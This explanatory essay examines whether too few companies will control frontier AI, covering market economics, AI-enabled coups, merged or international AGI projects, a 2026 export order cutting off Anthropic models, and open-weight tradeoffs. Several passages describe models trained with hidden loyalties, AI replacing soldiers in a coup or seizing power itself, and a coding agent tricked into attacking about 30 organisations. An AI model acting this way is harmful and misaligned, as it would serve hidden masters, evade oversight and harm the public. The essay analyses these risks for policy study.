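Suppose AI developers together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $20 billion a year on research and training to keep up. The market can then support five developers. If the required spending grows 3.5-fold a year and earnings grow threefold, the market can support three developers after two years. If earnings instead grow fourfold a year, it can support six. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether earnings or required spending will grow faster.

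A developer's success can also help it stay ahead. Users' conversations give it more training data, although Korinek and Vipra don't think this data is the main source of better models. They describe a potentially stronger effect, the intelligence feedback loop, in which the company with the best internal model uses it to speed up research on the next one. If a company eight months ahead works 25% faster than its rival, it will be 11 months ahead a year later.

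Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where companies competed at a loss for years until a few survivors dominated. Some AI start-ups have already dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, one of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

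### Evidence of competition

The best evidence against this worry comes from the same paper. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' preferences. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-placed one on a given request. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

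This evidence shows that competition was fierce in 2024, but it doesn't show that competition will last, because one would also expect a price war before weaker firms are forced out. Similar models also don't guarantee similar income. China's leading AI firms have models only months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they earn far less.

The size of the problem depends on what customers need. Customers satisfied with last year's abilities can choose among many models, including free open-weight ones. A company that needs the newest abilities, for example to find security flaws before attackers do, may have only two or three choices.

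Developers can also compete fiercely while depending on the same suppliers. By Akimitsu's concentration index, use of frontier models is about as concentrated as it would be if nearly nine providers had equal shares, but a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips require. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models from different companies may run on the same cloud. Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer.

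### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group could manage without the soldiers and officials.

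AI could help one person or a small group seize power in several ways. A president could fill the armed forces with AI that obeys the president instead of the law. An employee of a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later uses. A small group with sole access to AI far stronger than anyone else's could use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons.

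The number of developers matters most because it affects whether one of them has sole use of the most advanced AI abilities. If rivals have similar models, a government under attack can use one of them to defend itself. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are currently about equally capable, so neither company has sole use of the most advanced abilities for long, unless it has a much stronger model that it has not released. That could change if the feedback loop in which AI models help build better ones speeds up.

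Each additional developer adds another group of insiders who might try to seize power. If each developer has the same small chance of an attempt, five developers mean about five times as many attempts as one. Having five is then safer only if the presence of rivals makes each attempt less than a fifth as likely to succeed. That seems plausible for a coup that relies on sole use of the strongest AI, but less so for one that relies on a model with a hidden loyalty, because an army might install the compromised model even if many others were for sale.

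A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would also make it easier for AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time.

The argument depends on AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, and there is no historical case to test it against. Outside evaluators could make a secret coup harder by checking models for hidden loyalties and recording who uses the most powerful ones. But they would be a weaker safeguard if the government overseeing them were planning the coup.

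### Whether to merge Western development into one project

Some people have proposed that the United States and its allies combine their work on AGI in one project, much as the Manhattan Project combined work on the atomic bomb. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines the case for and against.

One argument for merging the companies into a single project is security, because spies would have fewer places to attack and the government could concentrate its protection there. But a merged project might employ as many people as the separate companies combined, or more if its purpose was to beat China, and any employee could leak information. The government might also be able to protect several projects well, in which case merging them would add little security.

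A single project would also have no Western rivals to race against. Hadshar and Davidson caution that teams within the project might still race one another, and that regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies a reason to scrutinise their rivals' systems, and a merger would remove that reason.

Merging the leading American developers into one project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. The five leading developers together used about 3.5 times as many chips as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. If a merged project could use all of those chips the way OpenAI uses its own, its largest training run could be about 3.5 times as big as OpenAI's, equal to about nine months of growth at the frontier. A longer lead would give the project more time for safety work. But China might respond by speeding up, and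 bureaucracy could slow the project down.

The main argument against merging is that nobody in the West could check the project. Customers would have no comparable model to switch to if it overcharged them or hid a dangerous result. Employees who objected would have no rival to join, and the government would have no independent model of similar ability to help look for hidden loyalties in the project's models. China's developers would still compete, but few Western governments would want to rely on them as a safeguard.

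In a rough research note, Hadshar and Davidson find it "very unclear" whether a single project would be better overall, but they tentatively guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. They recommend improving whichever arrangement emerges instead of trying to bring about a merger. This is sensible advice, since strong security and outside inspection would help with either one project or several.

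### What happened in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the department reportedly acted because of a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities.

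The department eased the rules for Mythos on 26 June by exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable returned to international users on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with tighter safeguards.

Customers couldn't protect themselves by buying access through a large cloud company, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Businesses in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and usually had no right to compensation. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

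American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to keep serving foreign customers. But the June order shows that this incentive does not protect those customers if the US government decides to cut off their access. A government can also restore access selectively and demand concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

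### What a national programme would cost

The chips for a run within a factor of ten of GPT-6 Astra cost $500 million to $640 million to rent for a year. Woodward and Rogoyski put chips at half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, with most of the rest going to research staff. A national programme might therefore cost $750 million to $1.3 billion in its first year. If costs then grew two- to 3.5-fold a year, the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give for the leading edge, the third year would cost $3 billion to $16 billion.

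A large, rich country can afford that. But with a tenth of the leader's compute, the programme would be about ten months behind in ability even if its methods were equally good. It would also probably depend on American chips, so a country that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies may come to depend on American chipmakers instead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

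Running existing models on domestic computers would be much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that doing this for sensitive government work and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. These models would lack the newest abilities, but much routine cyber defence, such as reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't require them.

Europeans disagree about which course to take. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published the day before the June order, depicts Europe collapsing into irrelevance after failing to invest in AI. Caudron's reply, *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, argues that Europe needs the most useful models, not necessarily the most powerful ones. Others would combine Europe's industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026)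 calls this "a recipe for further capture".

### The danger of a wide group

Keeping the number of developers small does not address the opposite worry, that too many people will have access to dangerous abilities, because each developer can have millions of users. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

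Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have been watching. They could also have retrained the model to remove its safeguards.

Restricting access can hurt defenders more than attackers. If a government banned a model, a hospital that obeys the law would lose it, while a criminal could keep using a downloaded copy. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides also had commercial interests, since open-weight models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and create demand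 for Nvidia's chips.

### Keeping the group small but accountable

Some proposals accept that few organisations will train the strongest models and try to control how those organisations use their power. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Hadshar's research group Forethought, explores AGI development by a coalition of governments. Forethought describes the series as work in progress. Its *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government.

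Forethought discusses Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s, as a possible model for the coalition. Members' votes in Intelsat depended on their investment. Following this model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Other governments would get a say, but if the United States held more than half the votes, those governments could restrain it only if major decisions required more votes than it held.

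A narrower version would let a single project pre-train models but ban it from selling anything. Competing companies would adapt its base model and sell the results, so the project couldn't charge users monopoly prices. The project would still be a single point of failure, because a loyalty hidden in the base model could pass into every company's product.

Governments could also leave the developers as separate companies and regulate them somewhat like electricity suppliers. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring them to offer similar customers equal access. That would stop a developer from favouring its own products or giving one bank better terms than another, but it would do little to prevent a coup, since plotters inside the company wouldn't need to buy access.

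### Widening access

Public computing is the most direct way to let more organisations train. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. If each processor were as fast as an H100, one site could finish a near-frontier run in about 27 days. But if a project had to share the site and received a tenth of the chips, the same run would take about nine months.

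Public computing can also be useful without producing another near-frontier developer. Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing capacity of their own to test companies' claims without relying on those companies. Testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so a modest public facility could support many evaluators if developers gave them access to the models.

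Open-weight models expand who can use AI more than who can train it. A country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but the developer also can't withdraw it from criminals who have a copy. Future versions may not be freely available, since China could restrict its developers' models too. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawful copies and the computers to run them.

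Korinek and Vipra also consider making leading developers share their research results, which would help rivals catch up. This carries a safety risk, because methods for building more capable models may also make them more dangerous. Rules that make it easier for customers to switch between existing models would increase competition without giving anyone a new dangerous ability.

| Proposal | Effect on who can train near the frontier | Check on power | Main weakness |
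|---|---|---|---|
| Single Western project | Merges Western developers into one | Government oversight | No Western rival to expose abuses |
| International project | Gives the lead to one coalition | Votes of member governments | The largest member may dominate |
| Equal-access rules | Little change | Customers get similar terms | Insiders can still misuse the models |
| Public computing | May add a few developers | Independent researchers can test claims | Costs rise with the frontier |
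| Open-weight models | Little change | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy | Attackers keep their copies too |

### Four ways the market could develop

The best choice among these proposals depends partly on how the market develops. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four scenarios that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most |
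|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that build and distribute applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Companies with specialised data and industry knowledge |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and large technology companies |

According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify the leading developers' current valuations. The danger of a coup is also greatest under Big AI, because one developer could have abilities that nobody else could match. Under Generic AI, many organisations could train strong models, so no single company could cut a country off, but dangerous abilities would be widely available.

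In the Brent Crude AI scenario, named after a type of crude oil, customers could easily switch between a few similar suppliers. That would keep prices down, but if all the suppliers were American, a single order from the US government could cut off foreign customers. Gahntz thinks the Specialized Frontiers scenario would be the best outcome for Europe because European industries have valuable data. In that scenario, a regulator that looked only at the largest training runs could miss the leading developer in a field such as biology.

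The cost of staying near the frontier is rising about 3.5-fold a year, which points towards Brent Crude AI or Big AI. Which of the two is more likely depends on whether followers stay only months behind. For older abilities, the market already looks more like Generic AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to match a 2023 model that cost tens of millions to train. A translation company that can use older abilities could therefore face a very different market from a national cyber defence agency that needs the newest ones.

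Gahntz recommends measures that would help in all or most of the four scenarios, such as making AI services work together, making it cheaper to change cloud providers, and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. Chipmakers and owners of computing capacity gain in all four. Even if training became cheap enough for dozens of countries, most would still have to buy chips from abroad.
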